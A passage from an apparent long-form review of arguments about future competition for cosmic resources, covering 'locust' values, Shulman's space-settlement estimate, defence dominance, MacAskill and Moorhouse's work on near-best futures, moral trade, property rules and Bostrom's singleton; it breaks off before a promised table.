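Dai also points out that people may not understand a clever rival's strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI assistant that respects its user's wishes may go along with the user's mistakes. He thinks nobody should treat successful strategy stealing as the default without a detailed account of how people would overcome these problems.

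People could have others compete on their behalf. In Carlsmith's example, parents hire a guard to protect their children, and the guard's work serves the parents' values. Carlsmith expects biological humans to be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers in the long run, but their values could still compete if capable AI systems served those values. He asks whether the values would be a handicap even if building such systems cost nothing extra.

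### Ways the assumption could fail

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith listed several reasons why good agents might be unable or unwilling to do what their rivals do.

His main example is locust values, his and Carl Shulman's label for values that seek only growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A locust that reached a new galaxy would burn the whole of it to travel to the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. A utilitarian can copy the paperclip maximiser without giving up anything she values, but to copy the locust she would have to destroy the resources she wanted to use.

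Good agents may also refuse, on moral grounds, to use means such as lying or stealing. The most competitive strategy may itself cause suffering. If miserable workers were the most productive, for example, a good agent could match its rival only by creating the misery it wanted to prevent. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies have done well for about a century, a period that covers only a small sample of the political strategies somebody might try.

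Good agents may have other handicaps. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so a rival can threaten an agent that looks after people by threatening them. An agent that cares what its successors value has to use resources to prevent value drift, while one that doesn't care can use those resources for something else. Some values may also be easier to persuade people of than others, whatever their merits. Agents that don't stop to reflect may act sooner, even if they would be appalled by their own strategy if they thought about it.

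Several of these could also handicap bad agents. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has to guard its paperclips and keep its successors loyal to paperclips. Honesty can be an advantage if it makes others willing to trade, and in one of the experiments with competing language models, the models that made the fewest harmful choices scored highest. Carlsmith admits that his method is slightly unfair, because he can pick the most troublesome rival from all possible value systems. The assumption could hardly hold against every possible rival, but the competitors who actually appear may not include a locust.

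Locusts could arise without anyone creating them on purpose. A company might seek profits to fund a hospital, then promote the managers who are best at making profits, until hardly anyone there remembers the original goal. Carlsmith suspects that competition generally pushes agents in this direction, because treating power as an end in itself may help them get more of it. Partial locusts would then appear long before complete ones. But he doesn't think any one set of values is the most competitive in every environment. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and locusts might likewise win in some environments and lose in others.

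### Why a treaty doesn't help

Agents that seek only growth would not sign a treaty against waste, because they want the very thing it would ban. Showing restraint in the hope that they will do the same is also pointless, just as a country that limits its arsenal will not persuade a rival that enjoys building weapons to stop.

Locusts also do more damage than ordinary rivals in the earlier contest, where two groups each own half of one galaxy and win shares of a second galaxy in proportion to their spending. Suppose one group consists of locusts, who spend everything they own. The table shows the other group's best possible outcome, in galaxies.

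| The rival | Best spending | Resources left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to split the second galaxy | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary rival, no agreement | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Locusts, who spend everything | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The good group could copy the locusts by spending its entire half galaxy. It would then win half of the second galaxy, as they do, but end up with only 0.50 galaxies. Stealing the strategy gives the two groups equal territory, but it fails because only the good group cares about the resources spent. If the good group makes its best reply instead, the locusts take 71 per cent of the second galaxy and start the next contest with more resources than the good group.

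Some growth-seeking agents would be easier to deal with. One that wants as much territory as possible, but doesn't care about burning it, might accept a border if fighting would gain it less. It would still have no interest in a treaty to slow down. The only remedy for the most extreme locusts is to stop them from arising or becoming powerful, which probably requires someone to restrain them by force.

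### Shulman's estimate

In 2012 Shulman argued that good values would be almost no handicap in a race to settle space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives.

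While they are racing, they need to carry only the instructions for what to do afterwards. Shulman estimates the cost of this in three steps:

1. A self-copying probe needs an AI system, star maps and a vast technical library, which might fill many exabytes of memory. (An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.)
2. Instructions to create good lives later might add one part in a billion to that. For every exabyte, this would be a gigabyte, enough for about a thousand long books. A simple order to obey later messages would take up even less.
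3. Memory is a small part of the probe, which also has engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment. The extra instructions might therefore slow the Eudaimonians by only one part in a trillion.

By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Collisions with dust and differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

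Shulman's figures are guesses, and the estimate covers only the cost of carrying the instructions. It would also fail if the instructions changed as probes copied themselves. He thinks computers can largely prevent this, because they can compare several copies and correct errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that at least two of them are wrong there is about three in a trillion.

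The Eudaimonians would sometimes burn resources too. By their own standards, it would be worth using up one star system to reach two more that they would otherwise have lost. But they would stop once they stood to lose more than they gained, while the Locusts might dismantle whole solar systems for a tiny chance of catching up with the frontier. Shulman thinks this difference matters least near the end of the race, when few places are left to win. The Eudaimonians have no reason to burn the last systems they reach, and they would probably stop well before that.

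Hanson agreed with Shulman that agents who control a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of the unburned resources, but only if they first compete as aggressively as everyone else, which takes great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient person. That seems right about probes, but somebody still has to decide what to program, and a civilisation afraid of losing might not choose patience.

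Shulman also doubts that many people would want to launch Locust probes, because the first launches would require a huge effort and few people would be inspired by a machine that only copies itself. This is a good reason to expect few complete locusts at the start. The argument is weaker if a launch takes only a small part of one solar system's resources, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, because a small group could then do it alone.

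### When a small difference in speed matters

Suppose two civilisations expand in separate directions for a fixed time and never get in each other's way. If one is 1 per cent faster, it reaches 1 per cent further and gets about 3 per cent more space (1.01³ ≈ 1.03), so the slower one still gets nearly as much.

On a shared frontier, a 1 per cent speed advantage can decide who gets nearly everything. Suppose the two civilisations start at the same moment from places 10 light-years apart, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The slower civilisation does well on its own side at first, but the faster one gains steadily and eventually surrounds it. Straight ahead, away from the rival's starting point, the slower civilisation stays in front for a distance equal to the initial gap divided by the speed advantage, which is 10/0.01, or 1,000 light-years.

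The table gives the results for other speeds, under the simplifying assumptions that the universe is not expanding and that both civilisations can reach everything within 10 billion light-years.

| Speed advantage of the faster civilisation | Furthest the slower one gets first | Slower one's share of reachable space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,000 light-years | Almost nothing |
| One part in a million | 10 million light-years | About one part in 8 billion |
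| One part in a billion | 10 billion light-years | About an eighth |
| One part in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years | Almost half |

The threshold is therefore near one part in a billion. Shulman's estimate for the Eudaimonians is about a thousand times smaller, so they would get nearly an equal share. He argues that any handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but that the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition ends before a tiny handicap can add up. However, if good values slowed a civilisation by even a millionth, it would lose almost everything to a neighbour like this.

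The threshold is so low because the rivals start close together. If they started a billion light-years apart, each would have a large region behind it that the other could not reach first without a big advantage in speed. For neighbours whose probes travel at equal speeds, the launch date matters more than the extra instructions. If two civilisations are d light-years apart and one launches t years after the other, with probes travelling at close to the speed of light, the later one's share of distant space is (1 − t/d)/2. At a distance of 10 light-years, a five-year delay reduces its share from a half to a quarter, and with a delay of more than ten years, its rival's probes arrive before it has launched any.

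This makes the pressure to act without reflection seem like a more serious problem than any competitive disadvantage of having good values. A civilisation that spent a century considering what to do with the universe could lose it to a neighbour that didn't wait. It could avoid this by launching spacecraft first, with orders to wait for further instructions, but it would then be competing for space before it had decided whether such a competition should happen.

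### Can settlers keep what they reach?

All these calculations assume defence dominance, meaning that holding resources takes far less effort than seizing them, so whoever reaches a territory first can keep it. Without defence dominance, the Eudaimonians could not safely stop racing and start building. They would have to keep putting resources into weapons for as long as the Locusts did, which might be forever.

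On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of what a war between galaxies might be like. Millidge imagines two equally matched civilisations, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. He concludes that a well-prepared defender would have a strong advantage, mainly because of distance.

The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. If it combined the output of a whole galaxy's stars, it could supply enough energy to pull the Earth apart in milliseconds, without warning. But the attacker would be aiming at targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a space habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second could be roughly 1,000 times the Earth-Sun distance from where the attacker expected it, well outside a beam that might be only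 a few hundred kilometres wide.

Projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but they are slower than light. One that leaves Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, so a watchful defender has plenty of warning. The defender could also make it miss without destroying it. Disabling its steering and giving it a sideways push of one metre per second when it is a light-year away would make it miss by about 35,000 kilometres. Invasion ships are worse for the attacker, because they have to carry fuel for braking, and the defender could detect their engines for thousands of years before they arrived.

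On this analysis, even a paperclip maximiser would leave its neighbours alone, since attacking them would leave it with fewer paperclips. But Millidge allows that an attacker who didn't mind the resources it used could bombard another galaxy indefinitely, and a locust that enjoys building weapons might do so. The defender would survive but would have to maintain its defences permanently.

Defenders would have less of an advantage over shorter distances. If the rivals lived around neighbouring stars, an attacker could aim a laser using information only years out of date, and defenders would have much less warning of a projectile. Locusts who emerged within our own galaxy would therefore be more dangerous than locusts in the next one.

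A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated an 80 per cent chance, roughly, that space conflict favours the defender in most respects. He concluded that if we did nothing to restrain locusts, we might lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. This is a personal estimate, and he gave only a short argument for it: everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can protect it with a small fraction of its resources.

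The figure also seems to assume that locusts would get very little territory before anyone else arrived. Defence dominance would protect their territory as well as everyone else's. Suppose locusts reach a share s of all resources first. They keep only that share if defence is dominant, but take everything if it isn't. With a 20 per cent chance that defence isn't dominant, the expected loss is 0.8s + 0.2, which is 24 per cent if s is 5 per cent and 60 per cent if s is a half. Even the commenter's 20 per cent is not small, since it equals the expected loss from a one-in-five chance of losing everything. He agreed that we would need serious precautions if defence turned out not to be dominant, or while we were still unsure.

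He also acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be easy to attack. A shell of solar collectors around a star can't dodge a laser, because the star moves predictably. A safer civilisation would consist of many small habitats that often changed course, but these would capture less energy and take longer to exchange messages. If the best use of resources requires large, settled structures, defence could take a lot of resources even when it works. This might disadvantage civilisations that want to build something lasting more than those that only want to move on.

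More seriously, someone might be able to destroy space itself. Physicists can't rule out that empty space could drop into a state of lower energy. If this happened anywhere, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter put the chance that a sufficiently advanced agent could trigger this "vacuum decay" at about 40 per cent, based on what the best-informed people had told him. Other destructive chain reactions, such as ones that make stars explode, might be possible too.

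Vacuum decay is compatible with defence dominance as the commenter defines it, because nobody captures any resources. But an agent with very little territory could use it to ruin everyone else's. Ordinary locusts would have little reason to trigger it, since it would end their own growth. The danger would come from agents who wanted destruction, or who threatened it to get something else. The only protection would be to stop such agents everywhere before they acted, because nothing could stop the decay once it had started.

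Defence dominance also has a moral drawback: if a distant region were full of suffering, its neighbours could not invade to end it. People who prioritise preventing suffering might therefore prefer a universe in which outsiders could sometimes win a just war, even though cruel invaders could win too.

### Does a good future need someone to aim at it?

Carlsmith's worry depends on the premise that a good future requires some powerful agents who are trying to make things good, or who at least care about good things. He states this premise openly and doesn't think it is obvious. If good things would appear without such agents, good values could lose the competition without the future going badly.

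Goldstein and Salib reject this premise because they think selfish traders still promote welfare. They apply the same reasoning to lock-in, arguing that a permanent set of values might still be compatible with the best future we can expect, as long as the agents who hold those values trade in efficient and well-governed markets.

The two sides may disagree less than this suggests. A baker who cares only about money still makes good bread, because her customers enjoy eating it. The customers are selfish too, but they care about something good, at least for themselves. Carlsmith's premise seems to allow for this, since people can care about good things without caring about other people. A future full of selfish people who liked music and company could satisfy the premise.

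The dispute is about what happens when nobody with purchasing power wants anything good. Carlsmith imagines a market of unconscious agents, one of which wants as many staples as possible and another as many paperclips. They trade and build factories, and both get more of what they want. This market could be perfectly efficient, but if welfare requires consciousness, none of the agents in it would have any welfare.

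A defender of the preference view could reply that only the preferences of conscious beings count. This excludes the staple maker but not conscious locusts. If they replaced everyone else and went on consuming one galaxy after another, every remaining being would get exactly what it wanted. Someone who accepts that this would be a good future doesn't need Carlsmith's premise. Most people would probably take the example as a reason to doubt that satisfied preferences are all that matters.

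The pursuit of power might also produce good things as by-products. Locusts would have to build spacecraft and solve new problems, so a locust world would probably contain a great deal of intelligence and knowledge, and perhaps consciousness. If no single strategy wins everywhere, it might also contain a changing variety of ways of life, as an ecosystem does. Cooperation would often be useful. Carlsmith is more doubtful about kindness, because it can be useful to be nice to the strong but not to the weak. He suggests that we might feel about such a world as we do about wild nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. But he thinks we shouldn't simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be terrible.

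By-products are also less secure than goals. As in Bostrom's scenarios, friendship or joy would last only as long as it remained the best available means to growth, and locusts would constantly search for better means.

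## A peaceful division of space among free owners

Suppose nobody starts a war, no tyrant takes over, no settlers burn stars to outrun a neighbour, and many free owners hold the resources of space securely. This is the most favourable case for the sufficiency claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a future could still lose most of its potential value, even if everyone living in it were content.

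*No Easy Eutopia* measures the value of futures using gambles. Extinction counts as 0 and a best feasible future as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two, and the paper calls anything above 0.5 "mostly great". This scale is demanding, because someone who rates a happy, peaceful civilisation at 0.1 must think that an 11 per cent chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than having that civilisation for certain.

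### Easygoing liberalism

"Easygoing liberalism" is MacAskill and Moorhouse's name for the view that material abundance and people's freedom to live however they choose are roughly enough for a mostly great future. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people, on Earth or beyond, who are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

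This description includes more than competition and the absence of tyranny. Farm animals suffer on a huge scale in free countries, so an easygoing liberal can't assume that freedom alone would produce the last item.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject easygoing liberalism because a society can have a terrible flaw that hardly anyone in it notices. Most people since the spread of farming have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or something comparable, and even the victims often didn't see it as wrong. Today, many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith, opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and others point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases. If any of these critics is right, most of us are living through a moral catastrophe that we barely notice.

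Rich and free people could make new mistakes of this kind. They might fill space with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves. Or they might live full and varied lives when only bliss matters, and so waste resources that could have produced far more of it. They might create too few people, or too many. In each case, avoiding a mistake according to one moral view means making one according to another.

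Goldstein and Salib distinguish their position from easygoing liberalism because they strongly favour futures with far more people, and far richer people, than the common-sense utopia. This partly answers the complaint about scale, but not the worry that people might fill the extra space with the wrong kinds of lives.

### When one flaw spoils the rest

A single flaw can do this much damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors. Suppose the factors are happiness, freedom, variety, fair treatment of digital minds, and good use of resources, each scored as a percentage of its maximum. A future that scores 70 per cent on all five achieves only about 17 per cent of the maximum value (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

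| Scores on the five factors | Average score | Value if the factors multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on each | 70% | 17% |
| 87% on each | 87% | 50% |
| 98% on each | 98% | 90% |
| 100% on four, 5% on one | 81% | 5% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a model in which a future's value is the product of five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible value, only about 1.6 per cent of futures reach half of it.

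This result depends heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also use its resources well. If the scores always rose and fell together, about 13 per cent of futures would reach half of the best feasible value, eight times as many as if they were independent. The result also depends on the number of factors, and nobody has a principled way to count them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, an average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. The model is too loose to support such a precise conclusion.

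According to the same post, the model leaves out futures worse than nothing because its scores run only from 0 to 1. If most lives are miserable, a larger population makes things worse, and multiplying two negative scores would absurdly produce a positive one. The model can therefore compare only futures that are better than extinction.

### Which moral views are so demanding

Total utilitarianism has the multiplicative structure, because total welfare is the number of lives multiplied by their average welfare. So does any view on which the value of one good depends on the presence of others, for instance if happiness is worth little without freedom. A view that adds up separate goods lacks this structure, so if happiness, freedom and variety each contribute a third of the total, losing all variety still leaves two thirds.

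A view can also be demanding because it is linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value, however much there is already. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. To come close to the best possible future, owners would also have to put nearly all those galaxies to one of the very best uses, which are probably far better than ordinary good ones.

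Many people would rather put an upper limit on value because the linear view seems fanatical. It implies that a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. But a limit on the value of the whole universe makes little difference in practice. The universe probably contains so many other civilisations that humanity could add only a tiny fraction to the total, and over such a small range even a bounded value function is almost linear.

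A low ceiling on the value humanity itself adds makes a good future easier to reach, but the result depends on how we count harms. Suppose one happy star system gets halfway to the ceiling. If we count harms separately and by the same rule, one miserable star system subtracts half of the maximum. A civilisation with 10²² stars could then make every other system perfect and still not get above half of the maximum.

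The alternative is to subtract harms from goods before applying the ceiling, which produces an easygoing view with strange implications. A million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of joy would count as no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make the whole future mostly great.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible moral views are demanding. Their argument covers only views that can rank every possible future, so it doesn't apply to someone who thinks some futures can't be compared. A future can also fall far short of the best without being bad. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes the warning that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow. An easygoing reader can accept the arithmetic and still call the common-sense utopia a good future.

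### What owners gain by trading

Even if the best futures are a narrow target, owners might reach one by making deals. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both sides think either that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, one person might agree to recycle if another stops dropping litter.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, applies this idea to space. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and care little about anything further away, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority can keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, so that both groups get nearly everything they want.

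The table shows when such deals work. Two owners hold 50 galaxies each, and the figures show what each achieves as a share of what it could achieve with all 100.

| What the owners want | Without trade | With the best trade |
|---|---|---|
| One wants only the home galaxy, which the other holds; the other wants as many galaxies as possible | 0% and 50% | 100% and 99% |
| Both want as many as possible, for incompatible uses | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
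| Both want as many as possible, and a shared use is 80% as good for each | 50% and 50% | 80% and 80% |
| Both want as many as possible, and a shared use is 30% as good for each | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

In the second row, both owners have linear values. Each gains as much from its last galaxy as from its first, so neither ever stops wanting more, and when a galaxy changes hands, the seller loses exactly as much as the buyer gains.

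Patient owners also lack another reason to trade with each other. An owner who discounts the future by 2 per cent a year values a galaxy she can use in 1,000 years at less than two billionths of one she can use now, so she would sell it to a patient buyer for almost nothing. Two patient owners would value it equally, so they could not both gain from such a sale.

The remaining hope is a use of resources that serves both sets of values, such as a society of people who are both blissful and wise. If two owners have equal resources, both gain from this only if each finds the shared use more than half as good as their own favourite use. Forethought thinks that this will rarely be true of linear values, because the best use on each view is probably very specific. Views that look alike can be especially hard to combine. For example, two people who want to fill space with worship of different gods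 have less to gain from a deal with each other than from a deal with an environmentalist.

Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may all expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. The peaceful owners here already have that benefit, and they need further gains from trade to do better than their own shares allow.

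### How many owners would want the right things

If trade can't do much for linear values, the outcome depends on how many resources people with good values own to begin with. As people get richer, they might soon satisfy their selfish wants and spend the rest on others. But some selfish wants have no natural limit. An owner might want more copies of himself, more shrines to himself, or more galaxies than his rival.

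Giving by today's billionaires is some evidence of how altruistically people would use great wealth. They give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5 per cent return. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. If these altruists are no richer than the others in that group, they would end up with about 1 per cent of distant space, and they might disagree among themselves about what to do with it.

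Even after much reflection, the owners may not all agree. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, reflection might lead people to the same beliefs, but those beliefs could be so alien that few would act on them. If there are no such facts, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up with exactly the same ones. Even two hedonists could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. People have thought very little about such questions so far, and their views may agree now only because they have not had time to diverge.

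Trade and partial agreement still make a real difference. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and arguments about trade and partial agreement helped raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Threats without war

The freedom to bargain also allows extortion. Suppose one owner cares about animals and her neighbour doesn't. He can threaten to breed and torment animals on his own land unless she gives him some of hers. He has not invaded her land or taken her property, but she will think the world is worse whether she gives up the land or refuses.

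Suppose owners use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats of the worst kind. Forethought calculates that if harms and goods weigh equally, this lowers the value of an otherwise perfect future by only 2 percentage points, since 99 minus 1 is 98. If harms weigh 100 times as much, the total falls below zero. Even threats that nobody carries out could do damage, because scrupulous owners would be less willing to make threats and could gradually lose their resources to owners who made them.

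The next table gives the likely results on different moral views, assuming that at least a small minority of owners, perhaps one in a million, come to hold the correct view and act on it.

| How value depends on goods and harms | If owners carry out no threats | If owners carry out some threats |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in resources | Probably falls far short | Falls short, and further if harms weigh heavily |
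| Low ceiling, harms counted separately | Mostly great | Worth nothing or less |
| Low ceiling on goods minus harms, harms weigh heavily | Mostly great | Probably falls far short |
| Low ceiling on goods minus harms, harms don't weigh heavily | Mostly great | Mostly great |

A law against extortion would therefore be very valuable, but it is hard to say exactly what it should forbid. Existing laws ban many threats but allow a man to tell a friend that he will be miserable unless she gives him money. Forethought also doubts that all owners would accept a law strict enough to work.

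Owners might cause suffering because they find it useful, even if they threaten no one. If the law treats digital minds as software, an owner could run millions of miserable workers without violating anyone's rights. Such suffering is stronger evidence against the sufficiency claim than a shortfall from the best feasible future, because easygoing liberals would also call it bad. They could demand a ban on such treatment, but that would be a further condition, and somebody would have to enforce it on every owner's land.

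### Whoever gets there first

Who ends up owning space depends on the rule for claiming it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill thinks the rule may well be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab a resource keeps it indefinitely. He thinks this is very unlikely to be the best rule and could waste almost all potential value.

One of his worries is that a small group could capture much of the Sun's energy and become more powerful than everyone else combined, since the Sun gives out more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. With fewer owners, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view, and there are fewer partners for moral trade. He also expects people to realise that large-scale settlement is coming only a short time, perhaps a few years, before it happens.

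Goldstein and Salib reply that the first owners need not stay dominant. Owners can resell what they hold, so resources should move to whoever values them most. Goldstein and Salib again cite Standard Oil and U.S. Steel, early giants that lost their dominance.

This history is a poor guide to a world in which people own all the matter and energy within reach. Standard Oil's rivals could drill in new places, and its customers could switch to other fuels. Nobody can discover a new supply of matter once all of it has an owner, and nothing can replace energy in general. A government could break up Standard Oil because the company operated in its territory. An owner many light-years away could refuse to comply, and if defence is dominant, nobody could easily force him to.

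Resale works better when owners have limited wants. If everyone alive today received an equal share of 20 billion galaxies, each person would have more than two, and most people would probably sell theirs for a comfortable life nearby. But a person with no resources, whose work nobody needs, couldn't buy one, however well she would use it. Owners with linear wants won't sell unless they get something at least as useful in return, which in a fully claimed universe mostly means other resources or better ways of using them.

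### Specialisation and invention

Goldstein and Salib think that even owners with linear values would keep trading, because they could exchange better methods. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion while another learns to turn matter into computers more efficiently. Both could then do more with their resources, even if they disagreed about what to use them for.

This rightly corrects the claim that such owners have nothing to exchange. Suppose one owner holds 90 units of matter and an inventor holds 10. If the inventor finds a method that gets 10 per cent more out of every unit, the large owner would trade up to about 8 units for it, because 82 units used the new way yield as much as 90 used the old way. If the method doubled the yield, he would trade up to 45, and the inventor could end up with more than half of all the matter. A few major discoveries could therefore break up a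 concentrated holding.

But the large owner can also do research, with nine times the resources, and a method is hard to sell once others have copied it. The opportunity to gain from research would shrink as technology approached its physical limits, and the division of resources at that point could become permanent. Gains from faster travel would be small, because a delay does very little harm when nobody is racing.

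More output also doesn't bring the future closer to the best feasible one. Suppose that people with the correct values own 1 per cent of all resources and a new method doubles what everyone can produce. The value they produce doubles, but so does the value of the best feasible future, so they still achieve only 1 per cent of it. They can raise that percentage only by selling inventions for a larger share of the resources, and people with worse values can do that too.

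Goldstein and Salib also warn that the alternatives to first claims have drawbacks. Shared ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to good use, and dividing resources among billions of people makes large holdings expensive to assemble, since any small owner can hold out for a high price. They prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if people get them by arriving first. But they also expect AI to make bargaining almost free. If it does, small holdings would cost little to combine, and resources would reach efficient uses whoever owned them at the start. First claims and equal shares would then differ mainly in who gets rich, and efficiency would give no strong reason to prefer first claims.

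Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a less permanent arrangement, in which major treaties on space resources would include reauthorisation clauses, so that the rules lapse unless governments renew them. It also suggests preventing anyone from allocating those resources too early. These measures would leave time to correct a bad division, but only while somebody could still take back a claim from an owner who refused to give it up.

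## World authority as a remedy, and the danger of permanent tyranny

An authority that could take back a claim from any owner, however distant, would be what Bostrom calls a singleton. He argues that if competition would by default destroy what we value, only a singleton could prevent that. He treats whether anyone should work towards a singleton now as a separate question, because a world authority might become permanent and oppressive.

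### Changing what competition rewards

In Bostrom's two scenarios about uploaded minds, those that give up consciousness or leisure leave more copies of themselves than those that don't. Society could try to prevent the more competitive minds from arising, or it could change conditions so that they no longer have an advantage.

The first approach would only partly work. Error checks could prevent random changes when minds are copied, but minds also change as they learn and gain new abilities, and the results may be impossible to predict. Preventing every dangerous change might require a ban on personal experiments and social reform, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. In addition, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and he sees no way to make them disappear that is both practical and ethical.

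He therefore puts more hope in changing economic incentives. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that keep their full range of abilities. Banning outsourcing would be wasteful, because a rented module is often the best tool for the job. Nor would the government need to eliminate unconscious competitors, since some would be useful. Robots that own property might leave conscious minds with more resources in total, though a smaller share.

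Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete mind produces 100 units a year and a network of unconscious modules produces 110, and that each type's population is multiplied every year by a factor proportional to its income. If the two types start out equally common, networks will outnumber complete minds by 117 to one after 50 years. If the government takes 5 units a year from each network and gives 5 to each complete mind, each has 105 units and the two populations stay equal.

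Bostrom doubts that voluntary spending could replace the subsidy. People would leave the expense to others, and more productive rivals might rob the complete minds or use their own wealth to obtain favourable laws. Some complete minds would also change their preferences. If one in 1,000 did so in each generation and nobody changed back, half would have changed after about 690 generations.

### Why a local policy might fail

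Suppose that the region next door has no such tax and contains only networks. It produces 110 units per head, while the region with the tax averages 105. If each region grows in proportion to what it produces, the untaxed region will be about ten times as large as its neighbour after 50 years. The tax has stopped selection between individuals but not between regions. The leaders of the taxed region might foresee this and abolish the tax long before their neighbour overtook them.

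How much this matters depends on what the larger region can do with its size. If territory is easier to defend than to conquer, the smaller region can keep both its territory and its tax. It would still lose the race for unclaimed resources, which is a disaster by Bostrom's stricter standard. Someone who only wants good societies to survive somewhere could accept that loss and wouldn't need a singleton.

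Bostrom thinks some minds that value joy might survive a war over resources, because the sides would probably not divide neatly into those that value joy and those that don't. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had bound themselves permanently to an alliance, and some of those that value joy could bargain for a safe place in the winning coalition. But that coalition would be a singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one by agreement and avoid the war.

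A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine, and it might do little beyond enforcing a few basic laws. It could permit experiments and intervene later if one threatened its constitution. To keep control of distant colonies, it could postpone settlement until it had the technology to reliably give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey those laws and to pass that desire on. Even if its laws were few, the ability to build obedience into people's minds would give it a power that no past tyrant had.

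### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a defensive advantage large enough for societies to ignore their rivals.

Political units have grown from foraging bands to empires and superpowers, and if that trend continued, it would eventually produce a world government. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even if one did for a million years before breaking up, that would be only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

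Existing global institutions have little power to force states to obey. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. Assadi also considers conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar jump could take a country that now has 15 per cent to 95 per cent. But growth might speed up in many countries at once, and a poor state can resist a rich one if it has nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but the country has far more influence than that would suggest.

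Coordination can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot and moved to the next one each day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. States can sometimes do something similar, as they did when they agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

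Avoiding war is harder when states can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the territory 60 to 40 without fighting, but the stronger country might then use its gains to demand the rest. To guard against this, each could leave a large deposit with a third party as security. They might also build machines together to enforce the treaty, if neither side could secretly sabotage the design.

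That last condition is hard to meet. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote harmless-looking code for checking whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. The winning program could count an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have claimed to dismantle weapons while keeping them. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to overcome such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this will work, because the code of systems like today's may be no easier to understand than a brain.

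He is also unsure whether defence will have the advantage in the long run. Even if it does, people may be unwilling to give up present comforts to secure territory for the distant future.

### A lower bound on the risk

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these three conditions, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

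Assadi gives the formula but no estimate of his own. This table shows the results for three sets of invented probabilities.

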